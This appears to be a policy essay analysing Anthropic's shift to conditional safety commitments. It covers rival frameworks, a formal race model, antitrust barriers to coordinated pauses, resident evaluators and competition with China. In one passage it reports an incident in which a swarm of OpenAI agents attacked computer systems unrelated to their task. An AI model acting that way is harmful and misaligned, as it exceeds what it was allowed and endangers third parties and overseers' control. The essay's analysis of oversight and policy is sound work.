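The commitments resemble France's conditional ratification of the eight-hour convention, which also depended on what rivals did. France could tell whether Germany had ratified, but Anthropic has to judge for itself whether a competitor's case for safety is strong. It admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

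The policy also allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. If two companies each release an unprotected model, and either model is enough to help a terrorist build a weapon, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make almost no difference. Yet withdrawing both would remove the danger. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic has to explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, also have to approve.

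### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

Anthropic's two main American rivals already had policies that allowed their safety measures to depend on what other developers do. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends its measures to the whole industry and adds that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

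The OpenAI clause starts with a strict rule and loosens it if a rival misbehaves, while Anthropic's second commitment starts with a looser rule and tightens it once all rivals behave. OpenAI's approach is better for a company that wants to restore a common standard, because no company has to tighten its rules first. Both approaches are fragile, however, because one reckless developer could give all three companies a reason to be less strict, even if that developer had signed nothing.

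### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of this danger in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows the team down. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

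Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so it can adopt 0.2 more safety than its rival and still tie. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

- If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with a level just under 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the follower races.
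- If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win. That is worth almost 0.2, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. So the follower has no reason to race.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. In general, safety equals the lead divided by how much a team would lose if its rival won instead. If the lead were only 0.1, safety would fall to 0.2. If the lead were unchanged but each team valued its rival's safe victory at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the leader would choose complete safety.

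Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities. This counts against the hope that openness will calm the race, although knowing how careful a rival is could have a different effect from knowing how far ahead it is.

The model assumes a single race in which one team wins everything. So far, AI companies have released one system after another and several have stayed in business, so a company that loses a few weeks can recover. The model also assumes that every improvement in safety slows development.

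### What strictness has cost so far

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards that its old policy required for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. When it announced its 2026 policy, the company wrote that it had done this unilaterally and "at reasonable costs" (Anthropic, 2026). It gives no figures, but the admission is fairly credible because it weakens the company's case for loosening the policy. At this level of safety, the argument's first premise was barely true, and the penalty was small enough to bear.

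Anthropic expects the next levels to be much harder. It cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, said that protecting a model from theft by the most capable spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. This problem is different from the competitive penalty, because an agreement among rivals will not produce a safeguard that no company can build, though it would make it easier for all of them to stop until somebody could.

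Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation for giving up the promise. It also said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

The third premise, that rivals will not follow soon, has not always been true. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first, and that some companies later introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

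Something similar may have happened with outside evaluators. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give them continuing, employee-like access, and in October Anthropic gave it to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. But Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that an accord signed at the White House between these two events had advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI may have been responding to the accord, to public pressure or to its own staff, and the order of events cannot show which.

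Amodei argues that companies copy good practices because they compete for staff. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, likes the mechanism but points out that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to say they care about its practices, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits want.

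One customer, the US Department of Defense, punished Anthropic for limiting how Claude could be used. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused to drop them. At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, and Anthropic later went to court.

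This looks like the shipowner who loses a charter for refusing a "no crew change" clause. But OpenAI said its agreement kept similar limits, and if so, it did not win the work simply by being laxer. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market flotation on record. Money from investors is not revenue, and the label could have cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract did, but the dispute clearly did not cripple the company.

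### A company that slowed down alone

On 30 November 2026, nine months after declaring that it could not promise to act alone, Anthropic announced several limits that it had adopted alone:

- It had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved.
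- It would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.
- It was moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead.

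*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected a large competitive penalty, the price should have fallen. The rise is weak evidence against such a penalty, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news could have moved them. It also reflects only what investors expected, and rivals have not yet had time to use those six weeks.

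The delay may also have been partly in Anthropic's own interest. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A company that released such a model and caused a disaster could lose far more than it would from a six-week delay. When a firm expects to bear the losses from its own accidents, the fourth premise fails, and the firm has reason to be careful even if its rivals are not.

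The waiting period gives a better idea of where that self-interest ends. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help to build the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. A company that trained two such models a year would wait 28 days under the voluntary rule and 120 to 180 under the proposed law. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may grow longer, so caution about an untested rule may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably a rough measure of how much delay Anthropic thinks it can bear alone.

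Nobody outside Anthropic can check his claim that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, because he gives no amounts. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

### Was the old promise meant for exactly this situation?

Critics of the February change argue that a promise to stop is needed only when stopping would hurt the company, as it would when rivals are close behind. Anthropic itself now describes the old policy as one that applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A company that drops such a promise because of its rivals, they argue, is dropping it in the very circumstances it was made for.

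Anthropic's defence is that keeping the promise could make the world less safe, which goes further than the argument about workshops or ships. A toolmaker who restored his overtime limits alone would lose money, but his workers would be safer. Anthropic argues that if an AI company stopped alone, the public might gain nothing, because the danger comes from whichever company is least careful.

That defence depends on how much good a careful company does by staying in the lead. Amodei believes that it leads other companies to raise their standards. Mowshowitz replies that by racing to build more powerful AI, it also gives its rivals a reason to race, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still influence others when it isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, a pause that dropped Anthropic to second or third place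 would harm the public less than the policy implies.

There is a better argument for staying close to the front. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that studying the weak models of 2023 to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company that fell far behind might be studying the wrong models again. But this is a reason to avoid a long absence, not a short pause, and the old footnote already covered the case in which a rival had become dangerous.

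Anthropic also benefits from its own conclusion, and it decides for itself whether the conditions for being strict exist. The change made its later promises harder to believe, so a rival deciding whether to match the 14-day wait has to consider whether Anthropic will keep to it when the race gets closer.

### Would the companies accept the old rule if it bound everyone?

A firm that loosened a safety rule only because of its rivals should welcome a law that restores the rule for all firms. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter is evidence of what many staff wanted, but not of what their employers would accept.

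In September Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He thought all leading companies should act as if it had happened to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, according to VandeHei and Allen.

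His November essay went further and outlined a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and let the government stop the training or release of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. That last power would impose on every company nearly the same rule that Anthropic gave up in February. By this test, Anthropic appears to have loosened its rule because of competition, not because it preferred the looser one.

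The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said companies should prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. These statements are less informative than Amodei's because they commit the companies to less. It is easy to support a limit that nobody has defined, just as it was easy for the French employers to stop opposing an eight-hour convention that did not yet bind them.

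None of this had produced a federal law by early December. The companies had signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment but not a fine.

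### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20 per cent at a start-up with $50 million. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* adds that restricting open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would drive business customers to companies like Anthropic.

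The charge deserves to be taken seriously. Owners of large steam mills may have supported the Factory Act of 1833 because it hurt smaller mills, and Alcoa supported a climate bill that would have hurt Noranda. People who support regulation can be suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI regulated but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

In an earlier interview, Amodei answered that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" (Angelo, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his view that a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes win customers. His proposals are a better defence, because he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause even if they have complied with every regulation. A company that wanted a weak federal law to protect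 it would oppose both.

The speed limit would also be an odd way to hold back start-ups, because it would apply to companies that train models significantly more powerful than existing ones, and Anthropic is one of the few that do. Mandatory testing could more easily be used against small firms, so the threshold at which a law applies matters a lot. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Safety advocates object that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. A high threshold would answer Sacks's objection but would exempt those models, and the companies that make them could then take business from the firms the rule covers.

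### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice all call for leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts these among the successes of its original policy because voluntary frameworks helped shape them.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This helps with one part of the problem, since a company can no longer promise one thing and quietly do another. But the state doesn't set the standard it enforces, just as port officers enforcing the 1930 load line convention could not set the limit. The developer writes the framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped a company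 from replacing a strict promise with a conditional one.

The penalty is also too small to deter much, since a few weeks' lead in AI is probably worth far more than $1 million. European fines are large enough to matter, because they can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

The EU's law covers any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based. As with Australia's rule for ships' crews, a developer can avoid it only by giving up customers. But a port inspector sees the whole ship, whereas a company in San Francisco could spend months using an unreleased model to design its successor. Amodei therefore wants American law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally.

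### Why the companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wanted a 60-day wait, but each would fall too far behind the others if it adopted one alone. They could solve this by all agreeing to wait, but American antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts could see an agreement to delay new products as a restriction of output.

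Legal scholar Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust action may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing, although both could reduce catastrophic risks. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei agrees that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

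The government could remove some of this doubt without a new statute. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, suggests that the two federal antitrust authorities issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would lower the legal risk of joint testing. It would lower the risk of an agreed delay less, because a delay affects customers much more directly. Customers could also still sue despite the guidance.

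The law lets Anthropic wait 14 days on its own and lets Congress order every company to wait 90, but it may bar the companies from agreeing to wait 30. Coordinated restoration is the most important route for Anthropic's second commitment, because that commitment depends on knowing what competitors are doing.

### Checking that rivals comply

Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promise to wait before using an unreleased model, because the only records of that use are on the company's own computers. A waiting period, like the eight-hour day, is harder to check than a load line, which is marked on a ship's hull.

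The companies' answer is resident evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers and don't need the bank's invitation, evaluators depend on an agreement that the company could decline to renew if they became inconvenient.

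METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could make conditional promises more useful. If it could confirm to each company that the other was keeping an agreed standard, each would have the "strong evidence" that Anthropic's second commitment requires. In an assurance game, where each side prefers to be strict if enough others are, this confirmation might be all they need. METR would have to report on safety practices without revealing commercial secrets, both to protect the companies and because, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Google DeepMind and the other developers would also have to take part.

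### Competition with China

An American law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, just as the 1919 Act bound British toolmakers but not American ones. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a complete pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the race model, safety is lowest in this case, where a team thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster.

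He nevertheless thinks the United States is in a position to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the argument is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including three bills before Congress. Amodei also wants to keep export controls, which limit China's access to advanced computer chips.

How much delay the American lead can absorb depends on how long the lead is and how often the delay recurs. Suppose American companies were eight months ahead and a law delayed them by two and a half months with each new generation of models. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, the lead would shrink to half a month after three generations. The lead would last longer if the Chinese companies were partly copying American advances, because slower American progress would slow them too. Tighter chip controls could also prolong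 it. A short wait is much easier to defend than an open-ended one. The answer to the objection about China depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies knows well.

A common rule with China would require a way to check that Chinese companies obeyed it, and neither country is likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories soon. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a smaller measure, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It would let each country learn of the other's accidents but would not limit what either may build.
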